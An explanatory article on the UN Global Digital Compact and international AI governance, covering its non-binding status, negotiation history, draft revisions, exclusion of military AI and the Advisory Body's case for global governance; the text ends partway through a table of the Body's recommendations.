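# The Global Digital Compact and the International Governance of Artificial Intelligence

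## What is the Global Digital Compact?

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement in which the member states of the United Nations set out how they intend to cooperate on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York. It is the first of two annexes to the Pact for the Future, a longer text adopted as resolution 79/1. The Compact covers only civilian matters, so it does not apply to military uses of AI.

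Governments set themselves five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*:

1. Close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
2. Bring more people into the digital economy and spread its benefits.
3. Keep the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights.
4. Govern data responsibly and fairly, under rules that work across borders.
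5. Enhance the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity".

Most of the Compact deals with problems older than AI, such as connecting the 2.6 billion people who still had no internet access when governments wrote it. Governments promise to develop open AI models under Objective 1 and call on companies to identify AI-generated material under Objective 3, but only Objective 5, the last, has the governance of AI as its subject. It led to two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) is a group of experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties.

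### Legal status

A General Assembly resolution is a formal decision of the only UN body in which all 193 member states sit, each with one vote. Important questions, such as the budget, need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote because no delegation asks for one. Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss almost any international matter and "make recommendations" on it to governments, but gives it no power to legislate for them. The *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024), from the UN University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), explains that binding powers lie with the Security Council and the International Court of Justice.

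A treaty is law for each state that accepts it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. No government signed or ratified the Global Digital Compact. *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026), an analysis from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, contrasts the Compact's voluntary commitments with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first binding treaty on AI. A government that ignores the Compact may draw criticism but breaks no legal duty, except where the Compact repeats duties that states already have, for instance under human rights treaties.

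Lawyers call non-binding texts like the Compact soft law. Such texts can still have real effects, most immediately inside the UN itself. The Charter lets the Assembly approve the UN's budget and create subsidiary bodies, and the International Court of Justice observed in a 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs that the Assembly's powers "are not merely hortatory". So when governments use the Compact to request something of the Secretary-General, the head of the UN's staff, officials have to act on it. The Compact's requests include a proposal for a new office to coordinate the UN's digital work and a set of options for financing AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. On the day of adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that staff could not yet estimate the cost of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Compact had covered in two sentences, because nobody had decided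 how they would operate. The Assembly gave both of them working mandates eleven months later in resolution 79/325, as the UN's press service reported in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Soft law can also become the basis for binding law. In 1963 the Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for activities in outer space. States agreed on a treaty in 1966, and it entered into force in October 1967. They based it largely on the declaration, according to *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a history from the UN's space office (UNOOSA). The Compact is less suited to this route. The 1963 text already consisted of legal principles that could pass into a treaty with few additions. Objective 5 consists mostly of aims and instructions to set up processes, so little of its text could be reused in treaty articles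 on AI.

The Compact's ability to change what companies do is more doubtful. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) gathers responses from people who had followed the talks. Lauren Compere, of the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management, expected the text to help because investors can press every company with the same demands once a global framework becomes a norm, as they already do with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Barbora Bukovská, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, warned that the Compact's non-binding status limits enforcement against states and companies alike. The limit is clearest for companies, since governments only "call on" them to act and attach no penalty if they do not. Investors could still apply the pressure Compere describes without a penalty, if they care enough to do so.

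### Terms

Much of the argument around the Compact is about who gets to decide. Governance is multilateral when governments decide among themselves, as in the UN General Assembly, where only states vote. It is multistakeholder when companies, civil society groups, academics and engineers also take part. One example is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005. People from any of these groups can organise sessions and speak there, and nobody votes.

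Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was advanced AI when it came out in March 2023 but no longer is. The Global Digital Compact refers to "artificial intelligence systems" in general, without using the term "advanced AI" or singling out the most powerful systems.

The older, technical meaning of interoperability is the ability of different computer systems to exchange data. In governance, it means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical. For example, if two countries have different AI laws but each accepts safety tests carried out under the other's, a developer can test a system once and sell it in both.

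### Origins

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a Global Digital Compact in his report *Our Common Agenda*. The report responded to a declaration that world leaders adopted in September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, with twelve commitments, including one to improve digital cooperation. Guterres presented the report to the General Assembly on 10 September 2021, according to IISD, a research institute that tracks UN negotiations. *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes his initial proposal as an understanding between member states, the private sector and civil society. The preparatory track was to include technology companies, grass-roots organisations and individuals, according to the Global Democracy Coalition.

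Guterres set out the details of the proposal in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, in the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), usually known as Policy Brief 5. He thought cooperation was urgent in three areas: connecting people and supporting development, making the online world safe, and governing AI. He saw a "governance gap" underlying all three. Private firms develop the technology and governments regulate it late. He wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. Few public administrations can compete with those firms for skilled staff.

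The official United Nations text of the brief is sharper on AI than any part of the later Compact. Guterres wrote that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were explainable or reliable and before anyone had fully assessed the consequences. He counted more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI from many organisations, which broadly agreed that systems should be reliable, transparent, under human oversight and capable of being shut down. He wrote that a way to harmonise these efforts and make them effective across borders was missing, and that industry self-regulation was not enough. He also warned about military uses of AI, in particular weapons that act without human control. Governments later left military uses out of the Compact.

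Policy Brief 5 kept much of the multistakeholder design. Member states would start and lead the Compact, with the "full participation" of others, and any company or organisation that wanted to help carry it out would have to endorse its principles and align its policies with them. This requirement is much weaker in the final text, under which companies and civil society groups may endorse the Compact voluntarily and governments invite them to help.

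While diplomats prepared the negotiations, the two leading AI powers each took a resolution on AI to the General Assembly. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. It was the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored that one. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so neither power blocked the other's text. Objective 5 of the Compact takes up both themes and repeats the wording of the American one. By the summer of 2024, the Assembly had already approved the least contentious parts of the Compact's language on AI.

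### Negotiation and adoption

Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact and circulated a first draft, the "zero draft", in April 2024. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, a contributor to Hendrix, counted four revisions after that. Another contributor, Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, recalled that almost everything seemed open to negotiation, from the management of the internet to the application of human rights. He said China and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, pushed together for a more state-driven approach, and he judged the result "weak and vague".

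Towards the end the chairs relied on a silence procedure, in which they circulate a text with a deadline and it counts as agreed if no delegation objects by then. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reported that delegations objected repeatedly and that the outcome was still uncertain when the summit opened. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the outcome was unclear, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*.

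The uncertainty came from Russia, whose deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, proposed a late addition to the Pact. The UN General Assembly's *amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024) lists six sponsors: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The new paragraph would have affirmed that decision-making among governments drives the UN and that the organisation must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. It would also have had the Secretary-General check the UN's compliance with that duty and look for duplicated work. The paragraph did not mention AI, but its first clause was relevant to AI governance because a rule that governments alone drive the UN's work would have been hard to reconcile with the Compact's multistakeholder promises.

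Vershinin also objected to the procedure. The Assembly had resolved in 2022 that governments would agree on the Pact in advance and by consensus, and he said that delegations had never met to negotiate it paragraph by paragraph. Mexico's representative replied that nobody had raised the amendment's text in any of the many rounds of negotiation. Venezuela's representative insisted that the substance had come up and that the negotiators had ignored it. Russia had a case on the narrow point about advance agreement, given how often delegations had broken the silence procedure.

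The Assembly never voted on the amendment. The verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) shows that the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved under rule 74 of the Assembly's rules of procedure to take no action on the Russian text. The motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Sudan joined the six sponsors in voting against the motion, while China, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Malaysia abstained. Mwangi and colleagues reported the 143 as votes against the amendment, which is a natural reading of the politics, but they were votes to take no action on it. The count doesn't measure support for the Compact either. After the motion passed, the President of the Assembly asked whether he could assume that members wished to adopt the Pact, nobody called for a vote, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes together.

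The United Nations (2024) described this as adoption by consensus, and Guterres told the summit that it had produced the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI. Both descriptions need qualifying, because Vershinin had announced beforehand that Russia would disassociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact if the amendment failed. He singled out the provisions on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN's human rights office, and did not mention those on AI. He also called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". He was right that the Pact has only the legal force of a declaration.

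### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: Guterres publishes Policy Brief 5.
- October 2023: Guterres appoints a High-level Advisory Body on AI to study how the world should govern the technology.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, led by the United States.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, led by China.
- 19 September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
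- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopts the Compact with the Pact for the Future.
- 26 August 2025: Resolution 79/325 sets up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- December 2025: The General Assembly concludes its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.
- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Scientific Panel.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
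- September 2026: The Assembly's 81st session opens. During it, two countries are to begin preparing the high-level review of the Compact, which falls in the session that opens in September 2027.

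## What does the Compact commit governments to do about AI?

Governments promise in Objective 5 to create two things, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Almost everything else in its fourteen paragraphs (50 to 63) is either a shared opinion or an aim that each government can pursue in its own way. Governments use "recognize" to state an opinion without promising anything. They use "we will" and "we commit to" to announce action, though often too broadly for anyone to check. They use "we request" to give a UN official a task, and "we call on" and "we encourage" to address organisations that the General Assembly cannot instruct.

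### Paragraph by paragraph

| Paragraph | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Recognition | The governance of AI should be balanced, inclusive and based on risk, with equal representation for all countries and a part for other stakeholders. |
| 51 | Recognition | Many efforts to make AI safe are under way. The world urgently needs to assess AI's effects, and countries must cooperate if their rules are to be compatible. |
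| 52 | General undertaking | Pursue AI's benefits and reduce its risks fairly, in full respect of international law, including human rights law. |
| 53 | General undertaking | Govern AI in the public interest, support different languages and cultures, help developing countries build capacity, and address harm to jobs and the environment. |
| 54 | Recognition | Governance needs an adaptable multistakeholder approach, in which the UN has "an important role to play". |
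| 55 | General undertaking | (a) Assess where AI is heading; (b) help national approaches work together; (c) build capacity; (d) promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. |
| 56(a) | Commitment to create | Establish the Scientific Panel within the UN. |
| 56(b) | Commitment to create | Start the Global Dialogue within the UN. |
| 57 | Request with a deadline | The President of the General Assembly should appoint two diplomats to work out how the Panel and the Dialogue will operate. |
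| 58 | Call on others | Standards bodies should cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. |
| 59 | General undertaking | Promote safe AI systems that protect linguistic and cultural diversity. |
| 60 | Call on others | International partnerships should offer training and widen access to open models, data and computing power. |
| 61 | General undertaking | Use existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms for capacity-building. |
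| 62 | General undertaking | Promote cooperation between richer and poorer countries, and among poorer ones, on data sets, affordable computing and local solutions. |
| 63 | Request with a deadline | The Secretary-General should propose ways to finance AI capacity-building. |

Paragraph 56 is the strongest commitment, because anyone can see whether the two bodies exist. Paragraphs 57 and 63 are nearly as easy to check, because both set tasks for the Assembly's 79th session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The deadline in paragraph 57 applied only to appointing the two diplomats, so governments could have met it and still had no Panel years later. Governments did agree on the details, in the last weeks of the session.

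The general commitments are very hard to break. Paragraph 53 requires governments to govern AI "in the public interest", but the Compact neither defines the public interest nor creates a body to judge whether a government is serving it. A government that bans facial recognition in public places and one that uses it on every street could both claim to comply. Paragraph 52 is stronger, but only because it rests on duties that states already have under human rights treaties. Two weeks after the adoption, US Ambassador Chris Lu said that neither the Pact nor its annexes, which include the Compact, would change what international law allows or requires of states (UN General Assembly, *18th plenary meeting*, 2024).

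Paragraph 55(b) commits governments to supporting interoperability "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", as worded in the ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. Officials can do that by exchanging information at a conference, and the commitment does not oblige any country to accept another's safety tests.

### What is missing

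Objective 5 places no duty on the companies that develop AI. Paragraph 50 endorses a "risk-based" approach, which usually means stricter rules for more dangerous systems or uses, but the objective does not set the level of capability or danger at which stricter rules would begin. It does not require anyone to test a model before release, obtain a licence or report accidents, and it creates no regulator or penalties.

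Governments come closest to asking something of developers under Objective 3, where they call on technology companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label the models' output. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), a draft dated 11 July 2024, already included this request. It concerns harmful content such as hate speech, not what a very capable system might do or help someone to do.

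The United Nations zero draft of April 2024 did not contain such rules either, so the negotiators did not bargain them away. One reason may be that the UN's advisers were not yet asking for them. In March 2024 the Secretary-General's Advisory Body told governments that it would be premature to set up an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, reported this from a copy of the presentation. Governments argued instead over how large a part the UN should play and how much its new bodies should do.

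### The limit to non-military uses

In paragraph 4 of the Compact, governments state that they will pursue its goal "in the non-military domain", and because this limit appears near the beginning, it covers all five objectives. The zero draft used "non-military" only once, for the AI safety standards that the Global Dialogue would promote. The second revision, dated 26 June 2024, applied the phrase to safe AI in general and to training in cybersecurity. The drafters moved it to paragraph 4 in the third revision. The second revision had also named international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the foundations of digital cooperation, but the adopted text leaves it out.

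Governments clashed over the military use of technology during the talks, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, but the public record does not show which of them asked for the exclusion. They fought for it again a year later in negotiating resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue. The second revision of that resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the exclusion only in describing the Compact. The next draft, of 24 June 2025, explicitly applied it to the resolution itself, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In July the United Nations draft extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept that wording in the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the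 establishment and functioning* (2025).

The last change matters most. Under the earlier wording, the Panel's experts could have argued that the resolution simply had a different focus and that they were free to study AI in warfare if the evidence warranted it. They can no longer argue this, so AI that selects targets, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and the effect of military competition on how fast countries develop AI are all outside their remit, or at least open to challenge if they raise them.

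The resolution does not define "non-military", so the limits of the Panel's remit are not entirely clear. The same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army. The Panel can presumably study a criminal's use of the model to attack a power grid but not an army's, although both attacks rely on the same capability. It can probably study the capability itself as long as it writes about civilian risks.

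Governments discuss military AI outside the Compact. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Governments state in the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* that the resolution, in turn, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". A separate group of government experts in Geneva discusses autonomous weapons, and the Pact for the Future mentions this group under Action 27, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Outside the UN, officials from 85 countries met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported that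 the United States and China chose not to sign it.

Some civil society groups had objected to this division before the Compact existed. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI* says they were "deeply concerned" by the same separation in the American-led resolution of March 2024. The case for the separation is practical, since states guard military matters closely and the refusals in Spain suggest that including them could have lost the Compact the support of the two leading AI powers. But the separation leaves no UN body with a mandate to look at both civilian and military AI, even though the two are often the same product.

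### How the drafts changed

The title of Objective 5 became weaker as the talks went on. In the zero draft, governments would "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". The United Nations' first revision, of 15 May 2024, used "strengthen international governance" in its list of objectives but "enhance" in the heading further down. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* used the heading's wording. The second revision used "enhance" in both places, and the third removed "emerging technologies", so the objective covered only AI. Enhancing the governance of AI means adding to what countries and companies already do, rather than governing it jointly as the zero draft proposed.

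| Subject | Zero draft | Rev. 1 | Rev. 2 | Rev. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Vital" | "Critical" | "Important" |
| Safety standards and risk management | Harmonise them | Make them interoperable | Make them interoperable | Not among the aims |
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning if necessary | No interval | Annual | No interval |
| Members of the Dialogue | Experts from government, business, academia and civil society | Government experts on AI safety and governance | Member states, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |
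| AI fund | 100 million dollars at launch | 100 million dollars at launch | No amount | Secretary-General to develop financing options |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Adhere to it | Respect it as a voluntary instrument | Take it into account | Take it into account |

The changes on safety matter most for advanced AI. In the zero draft, the Dialogue would have included government AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, and would have promoted safety standards that came out of the AI safety summits. The Panel would have warned governments of new dangers. Both ideas were gone by the second revision, and by the third, governments no longer committed to support common safety standards or risk management. Safety remained only in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and in the call on standards bodies. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly later made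 the development of safe AI systems the first of seven subjects for the Dialogue, which partly restores the earlier focus on safety, but only as a topic for discussion.

In the first revision, the drafters also added the "risk-based" approach and a promise to address AI's effects on employment. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists two further additions from June: the aim of promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems and the paragraph on linguistic and cultural diversity. Both are in the final text.

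Governments negotiated in private, so changes can seldom be traced to a particular delegation. The best evidence concerns the United States. In a confidential paper given to other governments in April 2024, which Lynch saw, American diplomats called proposals for any new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature". They did not accept that the UN should be at the centre of international work on AI, and they wanted existing agencies to do more. They also doubted that a scientific panel could reach "consensus" on technical questions. Later drafts dropped "central role", changed "scientific consensus" to "scientific understanding" and reduced the fund to a request for ideas. These changes fit the American position, although other governments may have wanted them too. The Panel and the Dialogue both survived despite the American objections.

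China wanted the opposite on the UN's role. One of its diplomats said at the opening of the talks that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) reports that China later amended a passage on the UN's central role in AI governance, among other concessions, to win American support for its own resolution on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted that July. But at the Assembly's meeting in October 2024, Ambassador Fu Cong still went further than "important", saying that countries must "uphold and maintain the leading role of the United Nations" in governing AI.

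The Group of 77 (G77) had welcomed the "measurable commitments and concrete deliverables" of the zero draft, but the second revision removed Objective 5's only figure, the 100 million dollars. The group had more success on other points. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), it noted that the first revision had included several of its key points, but did not name them. That revision introduced the "full and equal participation of all countries" in governing new technologies.

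The third revision went out under a silence procedure, and enough governments objected to reopen 35 paragraphs, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy, wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) that the EU, the United States, Russia and the Group of 77 were among the objectors. Western governments disliked the new institutions in the AI chapter. The fourth revision followed on 28 August and, in his view, differed only slightly. Members of the Group of 77 and Russia objected again, this time mainly over human rights and internet shutdowns, he reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). The argument over AI was therefore largely finished by mid-July. Funding was the main issue left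 unsettled, and even after the adoption the EU's representative told the Assembly that a global fund was "only one potential option".

### Objections to the wording

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, negotiators made the text vaguer with each revision so that more governments could accept it. TechCentral reported that the researcher Alison Gillwald also thought compromises had weakened the final document. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* reports that the diplomats who led the talks had, from the beginning, defended leaving out descriptive detail because they wanted a "concise and action-oriented" text. But concision does not explain much of the vagueness on AI, because the zero draft's AI section was also concise and was far more specific.

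A better defence is that earlier attempts to regulate AI, such as the EU's AI Act, were not global. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* presents Objective 5 as an attempt to fill that gap. A text for 193 governments will be looser than one for 27. That is acceptable for the Panel and the Dialogue, which are more useful the more countries take part, but it is harder to see what anyone gained from the loose promise in paragraph 53.

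Critics grew more concerned about the Compact's treatment of human rights over the summer. The British digital rights group Global Partners Digital, in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), initially praised the draft for treating human rights as a principle running through every objective. By 19 July, a coalition of organisations was warning in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) about the state of the text. The coalition found the human rights provisions "not sufficiently robust", Lynch reported, and wanted governments to promise to refrain from mass surveillance.

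Defenders reply that the alternative was worse. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, from an American think tank, counts the inclusion of human rights law as a core principle as a victory over governments that wanted full control of their own digital space. The objections to the fourth revision support this, since several governments thought it had too much about human rights. The drafts also show that the retreat happened mainly outside the AI chapter, Objective 5. Under Objective 3, governments went from requesting a proposal for a UN advisory service on digital human rights to only taking note of work on one. In the AI chapter, the first revision made the reference to human rights law more precise, and that wording stayed. A smaller loss in that chapter was the mention of gender equality, which was missing from the call on standards bodies after May.

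Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) then turned to the new institutions, expressing doubt that the Panel and the Dialogue would take an approach based on human rights. Two months later, the Assembly included human rights among the Dialogue's subjects but did not mention them in the Panel's mandate.

In July 2024 more than 30 of the engineers who built the internet, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, wrote to Guterres to object to the process itself. They said the Compact would be "largely a creation of governments" and that some proposals could lead to more centralised control. Lynch reported that amendments from China and the Group of 77 had helped to provoke the letter because they would have given governments a "leading role" in running the internet. The procedure gave critics more reason to complain because the third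 revision, unlike earlier drafts, was not public when the coalition wrote its brief, and delegates had only 72 hours to object to it, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*.

UN officials answered that they wanted a broad range of people at the table, including engineers, companies and human rights advocates. The wording on AI partly supports them. The second revision described the Dialogue as a meeting of member states, but the third opened it to "all relevant stakeholders", and the final text kept that wording. Russia complained that non-governmental actors had too large a role, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The engineers were right about the process, however, because outsiders could comment on the drafts but only governments could formally object under the silence procedure.

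David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, told Lynch it was "not a terrible idea" for the UN to collect and share the science on AI. But he worried that moving decisions to UN headquarters would bring politics into technical questions, such as how networks exchange data across borders. That objection is stronger against the Compact's plans for the internet than against Objective 5, which gives the UN no technical decisions to make.

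## Why did the United Nations say that AI needs global governance?

The UN answered this question most fully in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report that its High-level Advisory Body on AI released three days before the General Assembly adopted the Compact. The Advisory Body found a "global governance deficit" made up of three gaps. Most countries have no part in the main international initiatives on AI (the representation gap), the initiatives do not fit together (the coordination gap), and governments and companies do too little to keep their promises (the implementation gap).

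The Advisory Body started from the fact that AI crosses the borders that limit national laws. Developers draw minerals and training data from many countries and sell the same general-purpose model in most of them, so a government may have no power over the company whose product harms its citizens. The members called the need for global governance "irrefutable", which is too strong, because medicines also cross borders and each country still decides for itself which ones to approve. AI's reach across borders gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't by itself show that all of them must take part or that the UN should be the host, which depends on the three gaps.

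### The Advisory Body

According to the UN, Guterres chose the 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, were the co-chairs. The other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan from China; and Anna Abramova from Russia. All served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit a government or an employer to anything.

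The members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and published an interim report in December 2023. For the final report, they discussed subjects such as health, children and technical standards with more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives", and received over 250 written submissions. UN staff also surveyed about 350 experts on the risks of AI and about 120 on its opportunities. The staff built the invitation list for the risk survey from their own contacts and those of the members, so the respondents were not a random sample. Americans made up 21 per cent of them and Chinese 4 per cent.

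The final text is a "majority consensus", and no member had to agree with every point. Guterres had also asked the group to consider a new international agency for AI, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being.

### The representation gap

Step by step, the argument is:

1. AI built in a few countries affects people in all of them.
2. People should have a say in the rules for a technology that affects them.
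3. Most governments have no part in the main international initiatives on AI.
4. Rules made without most countries also work less well, because they overlook some problems and leave places where developers can avoid them.
5. Governments therefore need a forum that is open to every country.

For the third step, the Advisory Body counted which governments had endorsed seven initiatives from outside the UN:

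- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the declaration of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023)
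- the ministerial statement of the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none. Of the remaining 68, 44 belonged to only one or two. The 118 were very unevenly spread across the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
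| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| All | 193 | 118 |

The figure of seven means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and only the G7's seven members could have belonged to all of them.

The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the Advisory Body chose to count. The Body left out regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union, and everything from the UN itself. Including UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which nearly every country adopted in 2021, would have brought the number close to zero. It is somewhat circular to set aside the universal texts and then find that the rest are not universal. But the members reasonably answered that, although the UN had produced texts on AI, it had no regular meeting where governments could discuss how to govern it.

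They also acknowledged that the seven are not always comparable and that some are open to newcomers, such as the OECD's principles, which any government can adopt. But they thought this openness would not bring in enough countries quickly enough. Membership was unstable even among the leading countries. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later.

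### How the figure of 118 spread

Other UN bodies soon repeated the number, but described it less precisely over time. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), a chapter in a report from the UN's trade and development agency, correctly says that 118 countries were party to none of the seven. In publicity for the same report, eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on online commerce, called these countries "absent". A UN news item in Scoop's *AI’s $4.8 Trillion Future* (2025) described them as "missing from global AI governance discussions altogether". That was wrong, since the General Assembly had by then adopted the Compact and two resolutions on AI, and every member state had been free to take part.

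The UN repeated the figure in September 2025, when it launched the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. UN Geneva (2025) used it to argue that earlier responses had been fragmented. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), said the seven countries took part in "all existing frameworks", although the figure covered only the seven frameworks in the sample.

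Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, still cited the number in December 2026, but it describes the middle of 2024. It leaves out the summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, so including it would reduce the number of countries that belong to every initiative counted from seven to at most five. The number also leaves out newer organisations, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists others, including an AI forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include several Central Asian states.

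Each addition to the list can only reduce the number of countries that belong to nothing on it, so 118 is now an upper limit unless some governments have withdrawn. The true figure is probably lower. The broader claim that most countries have no seat anywhere is no longer true. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the first international meeting on AI to bring together all 193 UN member states.

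### The coordination gap

The second argument is about fragmentation:

1. Many organisations write principles, standards and scientific assessments on AI separately.
2. No global mechanism makes the results fit together.
3. Incompatible rules raise the cost of doing business across borders, and countries that compete for AI companies may weaken their rules to attract them.
4. An organisation to which every country belongs is best placed to connect the others.
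5. The UN should therefore connect them.

The Advisory Body had good evidence for the first two steps. By its count, the main international standards bodies had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, yet they had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". The UN's own work was just as fragmented. When its coordinating board surveyed 57 UN bodies in February 2024, 44 replied and reported 50 documents on AI governance. The Advisory Body itself mapped 29 UN documents specifically about AI, none of them binding, and 27 older instruments that may apply to it, 23 of them binding.

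There is much less evidence for the third step. Many businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the members that inconsistent standards raised their costs, but the members did not estimate by how much.

### The implementation gap

The third argument is that commitments change little unless somebody follows them up, and that many countries lack the skilled people, computing power and data to act on them. The Advisory Body concluded that the world needs ways to hold governments and companies to their commitments, and a pool of resources for countries that cannot afford their own. It noted that developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters, but acknowledged this was a rough measure because most of those clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

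Making a rich company keep its safety promises takes outside pressure, while helping a poor government staff a regulator takes money and training. The recommendations deal mainly with the second problem. For the first, the members proposed little beyond peer pressure and countries learning from each other, although some of the organisations they consulted had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

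### The recommendations and the Compact

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, and governments treated them very differently.

| Recommendation | What the Compact contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | The Scientific Panel, with no timetable for reports | Adopted |
| 2. A policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | The Global Dialogue, with no mention of incidents | Adopted, with a narrower task |
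| 3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards and look for missing ones | A call on standards bodies to cooperate | Weakened |
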